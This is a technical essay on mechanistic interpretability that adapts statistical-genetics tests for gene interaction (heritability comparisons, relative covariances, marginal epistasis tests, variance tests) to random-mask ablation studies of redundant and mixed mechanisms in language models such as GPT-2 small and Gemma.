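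*Analysis of genes for alcoholism using two-disease-locus models* found signs of heterogeneity in the family-by-family scores for markers on chromosomes 7 and 15. But it did not support loci on chromosomes 1 and 6 that a single-locus method had identified, so the conclusions can depend on the model. Where doctors can recognise a subtype, as in breast cancer, geneticists can study each group of patients separately.

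### Evidence for several mechanisms in language models

Language models often have to retrieve one of several linked items from a prompt, as in "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie. Who loves pie?" *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) reports three ways models do this. A positional mechanism retrieves the name from the second clause because "pie" is in the second clause. A lexical mechanism retrieves the name linked to the word "pie". A reflexive mechanism follows a pointer to the answer itself.

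The positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms all give the same answer on an ordinary prompt. To separate them, Gur-Arieh and colleagues patched in the last token's activation from a second prompt, arranged so that each mechanism would point to a different item. In Gemma 2 2B, on prompts with 20 clauses, the positional mechanism determined the answer almost alone when it pointed to the first or last clause, but accounted for only about 20% of answers when it pointed to a middle one. There its signal spread over neighbouring clauses, and the other two mechanisms had more influence. The lexical mechanism mattered most when the answer came last in its clause, and the reflexive mechanism mattered most when the answer came first.

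They modelled the logit of the item in clause i as a sum of three terms:

- a bell curve centred on the clause that the positional mechanism points to, and wider for middle clauses
- a bonus if the lexical mechanism points to clause i
- a bonus if the reflexive mechanism points to clause i

The sizes of the two bonuses depend on the clause's position. This model scored 0.95 for how closely it matched Gemma's output probabilities, where 1 means identical predictions. A model that used only an exact position scored 0.44, below the 0.50 from giving every item the same probability. Removing the lexical term lowered the score from 0.94 to 0.75 when the answer came last in its clause, but only from 0.95 to 0.94 when it came first. One average weight for the lexical mechanism would therefore be too low when the answer comes last and too high when it comes first.

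The same general pattern appeared in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. Since the mechanisms agree on ordinary prompts, removing just one may change little, as with an OR.

Arithmetic seems to involve many more routes, each with a smaller effect. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch et al., 2024) studied four language models and found neurons that respond to narrow numerical patterns. One neuron in Llama 3 8B, for example, is active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and raises the logits of numbers in that range. For "226 − 68 =", it combines with neurons that respond to other patterns, such as an even first number. The paper could match 91% of the most important neurons to patterns like these.

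Removing all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on the prompts where that rule applies from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points. Accuracy fell less on other prompts. It didn't fall to zero, partly because the model also uses other rules on each prompt. When the researchers chose neurons to match all the rules for a particular prompt, removing 25 per layer brought accuracy close to zero in Pythia-6.9B. However, they had selected the important neurons by average effect, so they may have missed rules that apply to few prompts.

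A model can use different neurons on different inputs without using different circuits of heads and layers. Rai and colleagues later compared circuits in Llama-3.1-8B for five pairs of addition datasets. The datasets in each pair differed in features such as how many numbers to add. In three pairs, each circuit also worked on the other dataset, and in the remaining two, only one of the circuits did.

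In the same test on 136 pairs of datasets, across four tasks and three models, both circuits transferred in 43 pairs, only one in 86 and neither in seven. One-way transfer is ambiguous because one mechanism may contain the other. The seven pairs where neither circuit transferred are better evidence of separate mechanisms, and all seven involved IOI or entity binding.

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traces a circuit for each IOI prompt separately instead of averaging across prompts. In GPT-2 small, the circuits form two clusters, depending on which name comes first. In Pythia-160M, they form smaller clusters based on the prompt's wording. The name mover L9H9 appears in both of GPT-2's clusters but receives very different signals in each. If the indirect object comes second, the signals mark it as the second item of a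 pair. Otherwise, they carry more general cues about repeated structure. A language model wrote these descriptions of the signals, so they are only suggestive, but the example shows that two mechanisms can share a head.

### Different circuits, one mechanism

Circuits can also differ when the mechanism is the same. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) gave five Pythia models a copying task. Each prompt contains five words, a target word, ten unrelated words and then the first five words again. The model should continue with the target. They drew the words from four frequency bands and from a mixture of all four, which made five conditions. For each condition in each model, they extracted three circuits by removing connections that had little effect on the output, for a total of 75 circuits.

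Circuits from different bands shared slightly fewer connections than circuits from the same band. To test whether the differences mattered, Makou and colleagues started with the connections found in all five conditions and added those found in only one. They then divided the average gain in accuracy on the other conditions by the gain on the condition where they had found the extra connections. A result of 100% means that the extra connections help the other conditions, on average, as much as the one where they were found.

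To check that their method could detect two mechanisms when both exist, the researchers trained small transformers to copy a word from the prompt after one cue and to answer from a memorised table after another. In six of these models, removing attention heads impaired only copying, and removing MLP layers impaired only the memorised answers.

| | Word frequency, five Pythia models | Copying or memorised table, six small models |
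|---|---|---|
| Overlap of circuits, same condition | 0.385–0.795 | 0.789 |
| Overlap of circuits, different conditions | 0.366–0.763 | 0.211 |
| Gain on other conditions, relative to own | 81–97% | −6% |

Overlap is the number of shared connections divided by the number found in either circuit. The extra connections helped almost equally on all word frequencies, but did not help at all across the two known routes. Only 1–2% of the connections specific to one condition reappeared in all three extractions, so most of them reflect arbitrary choices between connections that can replace one another. Swapping activations between frequency bands also worked as well as swapping them within one.

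The extra connections helped slightly more on their own condition, by 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points. This advantage disappeared when the researchers replaced activations with zero, but doing so also reduced accuracy to near chance in the larger models, making the comparison less sensitive.

These results don't contradict the evidence for several mechanisms, because changing how common the words are leaves the copying rule the same, whereas changing the order of names or the position of an answer may change it. The tests also compared only the connections between components, so they could miss a difference in the signals inside them, like the one in L9H9. But the results show that low overlap is weak evidence of separate mechanisms. One-way transfer is weak evidence too. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the two bands of less common words reached 92.1% accuracy on the two bands of more common words,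 while circuits from the more common bands reached only 71.7% on the less common ones, probably because the circuits for less common words were larger.

### Grouping inputs and testing the groups

To check for a mixture, a researcher should record each component's effect on every input and plot the distribution for each component. Head A would have peaks at 0 and 1.2, and head B would have peaks at 0.9 and −0.9. Logits are a better measure than accuracy because each answer is either right or wrong, which can create separate peaks even without a mixture. The sample also has to be large enough to include rare routes. If 2% of inputs use a route, a random sample of 100 has a 13% chance of containing none of them.

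The researcher can then use half of the inputs to form groups with similar effects. Rai and colleagues did this by listing the connections that carried 99% of the total attribution on each input and grouping inputs with similar lists. The method fully separated inputs from different tasks. It also mostly separated the datasets in the seven pairs where neither circuit transferred. The resulting circuits clearly worked on different datasets in four of those seven pairs, compared with two for random groups. For the other 129 pairs, the method was not consistently better than random grouping.

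Clustering produces groups even from pure noise, so the researcher needs to test the groups on the other half of the inputs. Assigning those inputs to groups by their measured effects would make the test circular. If an input joins a group because removing head A hurts the model's performance on it, removing head A will seem important for that group. It is safer to find a visible property of the inputs that distinguishes the groups, such as the order of the names, and assign the new inputs by that.

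Let set A contain the components that seemed important for group 1, and set B those that seemed important for group 2. The final test is to remove each set on new inputs from both groups. The table shows the losses to expect.

| Mechanism | Remove A, group 1 | Remove A, group 2 | Remove B, group 1 | Remove B, group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A separate route for each group | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| One mechanism, with group 1 more sensitive | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
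| Either route enough in both groups | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A single number summarises each row:

(A's loss in group 1 − A's loss in group 2) − (B's loss in group 1 − B's loss in group 2)

The value is 2 for separate routes and 0 for the other two rows. The researcher should compare it with the values from random groups of the same sizes, and repeat the search several times to see which components recur. If removing each set on its own causes no loss, the researcher should remove both together.

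## Testing for interaction before the partners are known

Removing two sets of components together shows whether they interact, but the researcher has to choose the sets first. The attention heads of GPT-2 small alone form 487,344 groups of three. Geneticists often work with hundreds of thousands of variants, so they have developed tests that detect interaction without identifying the partners. Four of these tests suit random-mask experiments, in which a researcher removes each component with probability r on every run. The mask is the list of components removed on one run.

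### Comparing an additive fit with the total variance

The simplest test compares the variance explained by a sum of single effects with the total explainable variance. In genetics, these are narrow-sense and broad-sense heritability. Zuk and colleagues note that broad-sense heritability is easy to estimate from relatives, but that nobody has a practical way to calculate it from known variants. Laboratory organisms allow a cleaner comparison, as in the yeast cross where additive effects left much of the genetic variance unexplained.

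In a network, the researcher regresses the output y on the masks:

y = b₀ + b₁m₁ + b₂m₂ + … + residual

interaction share = 1 − (additive variance / reproducible variance)

Here mᵢ is 1 if the run removes component i and 0 otherwise. The reproducible variance is the part of the output's variance that recurs when the researcher reuses the same masks. With a single prompt and fixed replacement values, all of the variance is reproducible. If the prompt changes from run to run, the researcher can run each mask on two independently chosen prompts and use the covariance between the two outputs to estimate the reproducible variance.

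This correction can change the conclusion. Suppose the output has a variance of 4, the covariance between outputs from repeated masks is 1, and the additive fit explains a variance of 0.8. The fit explains 80% of the reproducible variance, although its R² of only 20% might suggest strong interactions. The remaining variance of 3 depends on the prompts and includes any component effects that differ between them, so this version of the test can miss a mixture mechanism.

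The regression also needs many more runs than components. With 144 heads and 1,000 runs, it would appear to explain about 14% of the variance in pure noise, so the researcher should measure the fit on new runs.

Researchers have already used this test on networks. Ma and colleagues applied it to the features of sparse dictionaries. Kramár and colleagues used a closely related calculation to estimate single effects. Their subset estimator patches a random set of components on each run and gives each component the score

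score = average effect of the runs that patch it − average effect of the runs that don't

Because the masks are independent, this estimates the same number as the component's regression coefficient. Kramár and colleagues say openly that the method assumes "node additivity", meaning that the effect of patching a set is roughly the sum of its members' single effects. They also work out the error when pairs of components interact:

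expected score = single effect + r × (sum of the component's interactions with all others)

When a lamp starts with both switches on, each switch has a single effect of 0 and an interaction of 1, so its expected score is r. Each part of an AND has an expected score of 1 − r.

Kramár and colleagues want the single effect, so they treat the extra term as bias. They patched each component with a probability of 0.01 or 0.03, having found that higher rates consistently did worse. A researcher looking for redundancy would want the opposite, because the extra term contains the interaction. Repeating the experiment at two removal rates isolates it:

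sum of interactions = (score at r₂ − score at r₁) / (r₂ − r₁)

Between r = 0.1 and r = 0.5, the lamp's score rises from 0.1 to 0.5, a slope of +1. The AND's score falls from 0.9 to 0.5, a slope of −1. An additive component has the same score at both rates. Geneticists can make this comparison only where they find or breed populations with different variant frequencies, as with maize.

The rates must be high enough to switch off all the routes together fairly often. At r = 0.01, the variance of the lamp's output is about 0.0001, so effects elsewhere in the network would easily hide it. At r = 0.5, the variance is 0.1875. Switching off all the routes together is harder when there are more of them. Each route in an OR of eight has an expected score of r⁷, which is still below 0.01 at r = 0.5.

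Kramár and colleagues also tested a method that patches fixed blocks of components, then patches the members of the highest-scoring blocks one at a time. If both routes of an OR fall in the same block, the block scores 1 and each route scores 0. This mismatch would be good evidence of redundancy, but the published procedure returns only the scores for individual components.

### Treating runs as relatives

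Relatives with less DNA in common have less similar traits, and interactions make the similarity fall faster. Suppose the genotypes of two relatives have correlation ρ at every locus. If they share no environment and dominance is absent, the covariance of their traits is

C(ρ) = ρV₁ + ρ²V₂ + ρ³V₃ + …

where V₁ is the additive variance and Vₖ is the variance from interactions among k loci. The correlation ρ is 1 for identical twins, ½ for siblings and ⅛ for first cousins. If the trait is additive, C(ρ) is a straight line, and interactions make it curve upwards.

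Zuk and colleagues explain that this curve has been little help in human studies because it has only a few points, each measured imprecisely. Some kinds of relatives also share more of their environment than others, and this alone can bend the curve.

A network researcher can choose any value of ρ from 0 to 1. The researcher draws one mask, then creates its relative by copying each component's state with probability ρ and redrawing it otherwise. If both runs use the same fixed prompt, or prompts chosen independently, there is no equivalent of a shared environment, and the formula for C(ρ) holds exactly. The states of one component in the two masks have covariance ρr(1 − r), so the covariance of a k-way term is ρᵏ times its variance.

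The lamp shows how badly the usual twin formula can go wrong. At r = 0.5, its additive variance is 0.125 and its interaction variance is 0.0625, so

C(1) = 0.125 + 0.0625 = 0.1875

C(½) = 0.0625 + 0.0156 = 0.0781

2 × [C(1) − C(½)] = 0.2188

Dividing by the total variance of 0.1875 gives a twin-style estimate of 117%, although the true additive share is 67%. No real share can exceed 100%, so we can detect the interaction from the estimate alone. The table gives the same calculation for other mechanisms, all at r = 0.5.

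| Mechanism | Correlation between runs at ρ = ½ | Twin-style estimate | True additive share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| OR of two | 42% | 117% | 67% |
| Majority vote of three | 41% | 119% | 75% |
| XOR of two | 25% | 150% | 0% |
| OR of eight | 10% | 181% | 3% |

The excess over 100% shows that there is an interaction but doesn't measure the additive share. For example, the majority vote is more additive than the OR of two, but its twin-style estimate is slightly higher.

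The curve's slope at ρ = 0 is V₁, the additive variance. Its slope at ρ = 1 is V₁ + 2V₂ + 3V₃ + …, which is the total variance multiplied by Hoyt and Owen's mean dimension. Evaluating the curve at a few values of ρ can therefore show whether the interactions mostly involve pairs or larger groups, without testing any particular group.

At r = 0.5, the researcher can also compare each mask with its complement, which removes exactly the components that the mask keeps, so ρ = −1. If the mechanism is additive, the two outputs add up to the same total for every mask. The lamp's outputs sum to 1 if one mask has both switches on and the other has both off, but to 2 if each mask has one switch on. This test misses interactions among odd numbers of components. In a majority vote of three, for example, the two outputs always sum to 1.

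### The slope among distant relatives

Zuk and colleagues based their estimator on the start of the curve, where interactions matter least. For each pair of people in an isolated population, a geneticist measures κ, the fraction of the genome that the two share in long stretches inherited from a recent common ancestor. The geneticist standardises the trait, multiplies the two people's values and regresses the product on κ, using pairs close to the population's average, κ₀. The estimate is then

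additive heritability = (1 − κ₀) × slope at κ₀

The factor is needed because κ counts all sharing, including the average amount that two members of the population share. The relevant correlation is (κ − κ₀)/(1 − κ₀), which is zero for an average pair.

Zuk and colleagues tested the estimator on simulated data from their four-pathway model, with 1,000 people who shared 3.5% of their genomes on average. The estimate was 25.8 ± 8.2%, compared with a true additive heritability of 25.4% and a twin estimate of 54%. Measuring the slope among siblings would also avoid differences in shared environment between kinds of relatives. But at ρ = ½ the slope is V₁ + V₂ + ¾V₃ + …, which includes most of the interaction variance and would give 100% for the lamp.

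In a mask experiment, independently drawn masks have an average correlation of zero, so the factor 1 − κ₀ equals 1. The researcher could create pairs with a small ρ and divide C(ρ) by ρ. At ρ = 0.1, this gives 70% for the lamp, close to the true 67%, but dividing by 0.1 multiplies the measurement error by ten. With 10,000 pairs, the standard error would be about 10 percentage points.

Comparing every run with every other run is more efficient. A set of 1,000 independent masks contains 499,500 pairs, and by chance some pairs are more alike than others. Regressing the product of each pair's outputs on the similarity of their masks gives a slope that estimates V₁, without fitting a coefficient for each component. This is useful when components outnumber runs, because the ordinary regression then has no unique solution. For the 14,336 neurons in one layer of Gemma-2-9B, 10,000 runs should be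 enough to estimate the additive share to within a few percentage points. On a single prompt, the rest of the variance must come from interactions.

### Testing one component against all the others

The tests so far can show that a network contains interactions, but apart from comparing scores at two removal rates, they don't show which components take part. Crawford, Zeng and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting epistasis with the marginal epistasis test in genetic mapping studies*, introduced a test called MAPIT that does this for one variant at a time. For variant k, the model is

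y = μ + βₖxₖ + Σ βₗxₗ + Σ αₗxₖxₗ + noise

where each sum covers all the other variants. The numbers β are additive effects, and αₗ is the interaction between variants k and l. A study usually has too few people to estimate every αₗ. MAPIT therefore treats these numbers as random draws with mean zero, estimates only their total variance σ², and tests whether σ² is zero. For p variants, this takes p tests instead of p(p − 1)/2.

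The estimate comes from comparing pairs of people. Let K be the genetic similarity of two people across all the other variants, and let ω² be the additive variance from those variants. If xₖ is 1 for half the people and −1 for the rest, the expected product of two people's trait values depends on K as follows:

- slope of ω² + σ² if they have the same form of variant k
- slope of ω² − σ² if they have different forms

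If variant k interacts with nothing, the two slopes are equal. The interactions enter σ² as squares, so positive and negative ones can't cancel the way they can when a researcher compares scores at two removal rates.

Crawford and colleagues simulated traits using real genotypes from about 3,000 people. Variants whose interactions explained 1.2% of the trait's variance reached the 5% significance level about 30% of the time, whether each had 10 partners or 100. MAPIT did better than an exhaustive search through pairs when there were many small interactions, and worse when there were a few large ones.

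In measurements of gene activity from 462 people, MAPIT found 3,434 variants with significant interactions, near 228 genes. Crawford and colleagues warn against overinterpreting these results, because an unmeasured nearby variant with a purely additive effect can produce the same signal. They also split each gene's variance into an additive part, using the similarity K, and a pairwise part, using K². These match the ρ and ρ² in C(ρ). On average, the pairwise part explained about 10% of the variance and the additive part about 3.5%. The same warning applies to these estimates, and the sample is too small for precise figures on individual genes.

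### Larger and faster versions

*A biobank-scale test of marginal epistasis reveals genome-wide signals* (Fu, Pazokitoroudi and colleagues, 2025) introduced FAME, a program that makes the calculation fast enough for about 300,000 people in the UK Biobank by approximating the slowest step with 100 random vectors. Fu and colleagues tested 15,601 variants across 53 traits and found 21 significant signals. After they removed the additive effects of every measured variant in the surrounding region, 16 signals remained, in 12 traits. Five of these were for traits with enough data in All of Us, a separate American database, and all five appeared there too.

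In these 16 cases, the interactions explained about 0.3% to 1.4% of the trait's variance. That is small, but on average it was about 12 times what the variant's own additive effect explained. Fu and colleagues note that selecting significant results probably inflates these estimates, although the replication suggests the inflation is small.

The results also show why it helps to test for interaction before looking for partners. Twelve of the 16 variants interacted significantly with the variants on other chromosomes taken as a group, but tests of individual pairs found only one significant partner on another chromosome. Fu and colleagues separately tested two suspected partners of a variant in the gene PNPLA3, which affects a liver enzyme. Together, the two interactions explained less than 1% of the variance that FAME attributed to all of the variant's interactions.

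Two related methods pool information differently. *A scalable adaptive quadratic kernel method for interpretable epistasis analysis* (2024) tests all the variants in a gene together for squared and pairwise effects. It reports 32 significant trait-gene combinations from 9,515 genes and 52 traits. A network researcher could likewise test all the heads in a layer together. *Leveraging the genetic correlation between traits improves the detection of epistasis* (2023) extends MAPIT to several traits at once, because tests on a single trait can miss small interactions. A network researcher could do the equivalent by recording the logits of several tokens on each run.

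### Marginal tests with masks

With enough runs, a researcher doesn't need to assume that the interactions are random draws. A regression for one head in GPT-2 small would have a constant, 144 single effects and 143 interactions with that head. A few thousand runs can estimate these 288 coefficients, and a standard F-test then shows whether the interactions improve the fit. The same runs can be used to test every head. If components outnumber runs, MAPIT's model is still useful.

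Researchers can also do something impossible in human genetics, which is to change one component and keep everything else in the run the same. They draw a random mask for the other components and run the network twice, with component k intact and with it removed. The difference between the two outputs is Δₖ, the loss from removing k in that context. If k interacts with nothing, Δₖ is the same in every context. Otherwise,

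interaction variance involving k = r(1 − r) × variance of Δₖ

When r = 0.5, Δ for either of the lamp's switches is 1 if the other switch is off and 0 if it is on. The variance of Δ is ¼, and ¼ × ¼ = 0.0625, which is the lamp's full interaction variance. The formula covers interactions of every order, including the three-way term of a majority vote, which a model with only pairwise terms would miss.

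Testing all 144 heads in 50 contexts takes 7,250 runs, made up of 50 starting runs and 7,200 runs that each change one head. Removing every pair of heads once from the intact model would take 10,296 runs and would still miss an OR of three routes.

Both runs in each comparison must use the same prompt, and the researcher should calculate the variance of Δₖ separately for each prompt before averaging. If Δₖ hardly varies between contexts but its average differs between prompts, the component probably belongs to a mixture mechanism.

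A researcher adapting the procedure of Fu and colleagues to a network should also test every component. They tested only variants that already had a significant additive effect, which keeps the number of tests manageable in a genome. In a network, that rule could exclude the routes of an OR, because their individual scores can be zero.

Statistical significance is also less informative here, because the same mask on a fixed prompt gives practically the same output every time. With enough runs, even a negligible interaction becomes significant. The researcher should report the interaction variance and compare it with the component's additive variance.

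### Testing for a change in spread

A variant whose effect depends on other genes or on the environment can change how much a trait varies as well as its average. A variant in the gene FTO, for example, is associated with both a higher average body mass index and a wider spread. Kasapi and Stephan report an example from a discussion among geneticists, in which a variant that changes height by 1 mm on average might really change it by 10 cm in 1% of people. If heights have a standard deviation of 7 cm, such a variant would shift the average by 0.014 standard deviations and raise the variance by about 2%. If half the people carried it, the two changes would be about equally easy to detect.

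Levene's test is a common way to check whether groups differ in spread. The researcher measures how far each person's trait lies from the average of their own genotype group, then tests whether these distances are larger in one group than in another. In a mask experiment, the groups are the runs that keep component k and the runs that remove it.

Suppose the other components don't interact with one another. Let βₗ be the effect of component l when k is intact, and βₗ′ its effect when k is removed. Then

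variance with k removed − variance with k intact = r(1 − r) × Σ (βₗ′² − βₗ²)

The spread therefore changes only if the squared effects change overall. The table gives the output variance at r = 0.5 for each state of one component.

| Mechanism | Component intact | Component removed |
|---|---|---|
| ½A + ½B | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |
| OR of two | 0 | 0.25 |
| AND of two | 0.25 | 0 |
| XOR of two | 0.25 | 0.25 |
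| Majority vote of three | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |

Removing one route of an OR increases the spread, because the output then depends on the other route. Removing one part of an AND reduces the spread to zero. The direction of the change helps distinguish an OR from an AND, which neither σ² nor the variance of Δₖ can do. But the test misses the XOR, where removing A only reverses the sign of B's effect. It also misses the majority vote, because the OR and the AND it alternates between have the same variance at r = 0.5.

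This test needs no extra runs if the researcher already has results from random masks. The published algorithm for Kramár and colleagues' subset estimator records a mean and a standard deviation for each component, separately for runs that patch it and runs that don't. They use the standard deviations in Welch's t-test, which compares two averages while allowing for unequal spreads. Comparing the standard deviations directly would give a variance test from the same records.

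The algorithm's printed formula for the standard deviation subtracts the squared mean from the sum of squares once, when it should subtract it once per run. An output that equals 1 on every run would therefore get a standard deviation of 1 instead of 0.

The low patching rates that Kramár and colleagues chose also leave little to compare. At r = 0.01, about 100 of 10,000 runs would remove a given route of an OR, and only about one of those would also remove the other route. A removal rate nearer one half would work better, although heavy removal and outputs with a ceiling can both create differences in spread unrelated to the mechanism.

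### What transfers to networks

The last column of the table separates methods that researchers have applied to networks from proposals that follow from the formulas above.

| Method in genetics | Does it transfer? | Version for random masks | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression of a trait on genotypes | Directly | Regress the output on the masks | Tried by Kramár and colleagues for single effects and by Ma and colleagues for unexplained variance |
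| Comparing populations with different variant frequencies | Directly | Compare scores at two removal rates | Proposal |
| Covariance between relatives | Directly | Create pairs of masks with a chosen correlation | Proposal |
| Slope among distant relatives | With changes | Compare all pairs of independent masks and drop the factor 1 − κ₀ | Proposal |
| Marginal epistasis test | With changes | Test every component, and measure how its effect varies between contexts | Proposal |
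| Test of a whole gene | With changes | Test all the components in a layer together | Proposal |
| Variance test | With changes | Use a higher removal rate than the subset estimator does | Proposal, though the subset estimator already records the standard deviations |
| Corrections for ancestry and unmeasured neighbouring variants | No use | The researcher draws each component's state independently and records it exactly | Not needed |
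| Correction for shared environment | No use | The two runs in a pair use a fixed prompt or independently chosen prompts | Not needed |
| Dominance between two copies of a gene | No use | Each component is either intact or removed, so it has no second copy | Not needed |

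## Finding which components interact

After a test shows that a component interacts with something, the researcher still has to find its partners. In human genetics, the main obstacle is sample size. Zuk and colleagues consider two variants that act through different pathways, each with a frequency of 20% and each raising disease risk by a factor of 1.3. A study needs about 4,900 people for a 50% chance of detecting the variants, but about 450,000 to detect their interaction. With 100,000 people, geneticists would probably find all such variants and almost no interactions, even though more than half of the apparent heritability in this example is phantom.

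The gap widens when a trait depends on more variants, because the sample size needed to detect an effect grows with the inverse square of the effect size. If n variants share a fixed total effect equally, each variant's effect is proportional to 1/n, and each of the roughly n² interactions has an effect proportional to 1/n². Doubling the number of variants then multiplies the sample size needed to detect each variant by 4 and each interaction by 16.

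### The cost of a blind search

In a network, the number of combinations is usually a bigger problem than noise. The table extrapolates from the time Gong and colleagues needed to remove each head once, using one GPU and 48 prompts.

| Groups removed | GPT-2 small, 144 heads | Time | Llama-3.1-8B, 1,024 heads | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single heads | 144 | 3 seconds | 1,024 | 3 minutes |
| Pairs | 10,296 | 3.5 minutes | 523,776 | 26 hours |
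| Triples | 487,344 | 2.7 hours | 178 million | 1 year |

Testing every pair of heads in GPT-2 small therefore takes little compute, and testing every triple takes only an afternoon. But the three name movers and eight backup name movers in the IOI circuit form a group of eleven, and there are about 9 × 10¹⁵ groups of that size. Running many tests also produces false positives. If no heads interacted, a 5% significance threshold would still flag about 515 of the 10,296 pairs.

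Testing a random sample of pairs will probably miss the interactions if few pairs interact. *ApproxBrain* (Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues, 2026) studied a published simulation of the neurons that make a fly walk. It tested 24 random pairs of neurons and found an interaction of exactly zero for every one, although the circuit contains a pair with an interaction of −0.89. In GPT-2 small, 24 random pairs would have a 0.2% chance of including any particular pair.

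A search that removes components in bulk can be much faster. Mahdavi and colleagues first remove all the candidate neurons at once. If the simulated fly can no longer walk, they split the candidates into parts, test each part, discard any part the fly can walk without, and split the rest again. Five of seven searches reached 148 neurons, the size of the published circuit, within 66 to 97 evaluations, and three of those five found exactly the published set. In the ideal case, the number of evaluations grows with k log n for k necessary neurons among n candidates. That guarantee fails if restoring a neuron can do harm, as it can in this simulation.

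Because this procedure looks for a small set that preserves the behaviour, it would discard all but one route of an OR. A researcher looking for the routes can reverse the procedure by removing all the suspected components, then restoring them in groups as long as the behaviour stays absent. Restoring either route of an OR brings the behaviour back, so both routes remain in the final set of removed components.

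### Crosses and knockouts

Geneticists who can breed their subjects find interactions far more easily than those who study human populations. In a cross between two strains of yeast, every combination of two variants appears in about a quarter of the offspring. Zuk and colleagues describe an experiment that used such a cross to study gene activity. For each gene, the experimenters found the locus with the strongest effect on its activity, then looked for the strongest remaining locus given the variant at the first. In 67% of cases, the two loci interacted. This method finds the first locus only if it has an effect of its own, but it can find a second locus that matters only alongside a particular variant of the first.

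Interactions can be common without being large. *Pervasive context-dependent effects in the genetic architecture of complex and quantitative traits* compared additive and interaction models for pairs of loci in a cross of several yeast strains, where additive effects had left much of the genetic variance unexplained. For each of ten traits and each pair of chromosomes, it reports the strongest interaction between a locus on one chromosome and a locus on the other. Of these 1,200 interactions, 687 (57%) were significant, but they explained a median of only 1.5% of the variance beyond the additive model. The smallest interaction the study could detect explained about 1.4%, so many of the significant ones were barely large enough to detect.

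Deleting genes is a more direct test. In *Genetic Interactions Involving Five or More Genes Contribute to a Complex Trait*, Taylor and Ehrenreich (2014) traced an unusual yeast colony shape to five loci that produce it jointly. At each locus, they found one gene whose deletion made the trait disappear. The trait is an AND of five parts, so when it is present, single deletions reveal every part.

Detecting an OR between two components requires knocking out both at once. Zuk and colleagues mention "synthetic" traits, which appear only when mutations disrupt several loci or pathways together. One of their references describes an abnormality in the worm *C. elegans* that results from defects in two redundant pathways. Normal development is an OR of these pathways because either one is enough to produce it.

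### Starting from a known part of the mechanism

If the researcher already knows some components of a mechanism, one further scan can search for their partners. Gong and colleagues call their method conditional co-ablation. It starts with a primary set S, such as the three name movers, and measures the effect of removing every other head u twice:

score(u) = size of u's effect with S removed − size of u's effect with S intact

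The size of an effect is the variance of the logit changes across the whole vocabulary, with each token weighted by its probability in the intact model. The researcher therefore doesn't need to specify a right answer.

Testing u with one member of S at a time could miss a backup that matters only when all of S is gone. Suppose that A, B and C are three routes of an OR and that S contains A and B. C has no effect alone and no pairwise interaction with A or B, but removing all three stops the behaviour, so the three-way interaction is 1. Gong and colleagues prove that the two scans capture interactions of every order:

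effect of u with S removed = effect of u with S intact + sum of all interactions between u and one or more members of S

The proof writes each joint effect as a sum of single effects and interactions. Subtracting the joint effect of S from the joint effect of S and u together cancels the terms for every subset that doesn't contain u. The difference gives only the sum of the remaining terms, so positive and negative interactions can offset each other.

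The score also compares the sizes of effects and ignores their signs. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, L11H2 became helpful once the name movers were gone, and its noising score went from −0.36 to +0.24. A score based on the squared change in the logit difference would fall from 0.13 to 0.06.

Gong and colleagues tested how well several scores ranked the eight documented backups above the other 133 heads.

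| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Single removal, name movers intact | 0.603 |
| Best gradient estimate, name movers intact | 0.665 |
| Single removal, name movers removed | 0.758 |
| Conditional co-ablation | 0.941 |
| Same gradient estimate, difference between the two states | 0.938 |

Most of the improvement comes from comparing the two states, since a gradient estimate that makes the same comparison does almost as well. Conditional co-ablation takes 283 runs per prompt, while testing each candidate with each name mover separately takes 567. This pairwise version reached 0.927 without the higher-order terms, so those terms add little in this circuit.

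Although the AUROC is 0.941, only four of the eight backups rank in the top eight, and about six rank in the top 20.

The results depend heavily on the choice of primary set. As a control, Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for those that matched the name movers in depth and in effect when removed. The 16 best matches gave an average AUROC of 0.40, below chance. An incomplete set did less harm than one with unrelated heads added. One name mover alone gave 0.94, but adding four unrelated heads to the full set lowered the AUROC to 0.74.

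The joint losses confirm that the name movers and backups compensate for each other's removal. The intact model's average logit difference was 2.57 on these prompts. Removing the name movers lowered it by 0.28 and removing the backups lowered it by 0.30, but removing both groups, eleven heads in all, lowered it by 1.30. The losses from removing each head alone sum to only 0.67. The interaction between the two groups is 1.30 − 0.28 − 0.30 = 0.72, which is more than half of the joint loss.

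The test favours methods of this kind, because Wang and colleagues originally identified the backups by removing the name movers. Gong and colleagues therefore built a second reference set of five heads using only the intact model. Conditional co-ablation scored 0.983 on this set and single removal scored 0.444. But a much simpler measure scored 0.955 on this set and 0.93 on the original eight heads, without removing anything. It measures how closely the strength of a head's output rises and falls with that of the name movers across prompts.

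Evidence from other models is weaker. In eight of them, Gong and colleagues removed the four main induction heads, then used several methods to choose ten more heads to remove. Removing the ten chosen by conditional co-ablation always did more damage than removing ten random heads, but in three of the eight models, removing the ten with the largest individual effects did even more.

### Labelling connections as AND, OR or additive

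A researcher who doesn't know any part of the mechanism can look for particular kinds of gate. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) search for a circuit once by noising and once by denoising, then compare the connections each search keeps. They label a connection AND if only noising finds it, OR if only denoising finds it, and ADDER (additive) if both do. The likely partners of an OR connection are the other OR connections into the same component.

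The labels were checked by removing either one or two connections of the same type into one component of GPT-2 small. For AND connections, removing two changed the output about as much as removing one. For OR connections, removing one had little effect. For additive connections, removing two had a much larger effect than removing one.

In the IOI circuit, AND connections mostly came from heads with different functions. An induction head, for example, needs both a duplicate-token head and a previous-token head. OR connections mostly came from heads with the same function, such as several induction heads feeding one S-inhibition head. This agrees with what Wang and colleagues had worked out by hand.

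Chen and colleagues also show that a circuit can be minimal in two ways. The smallest circuit that reproduces a behaviour contains every connection of each AND gate but only one of each OR gate. For the smallest circuit whose removal destroys the behaviour, the reverse is true. Most circuit-search programs use noising and search for the first kind, so which OR connection they keep can depend on the search order or on random starting values.

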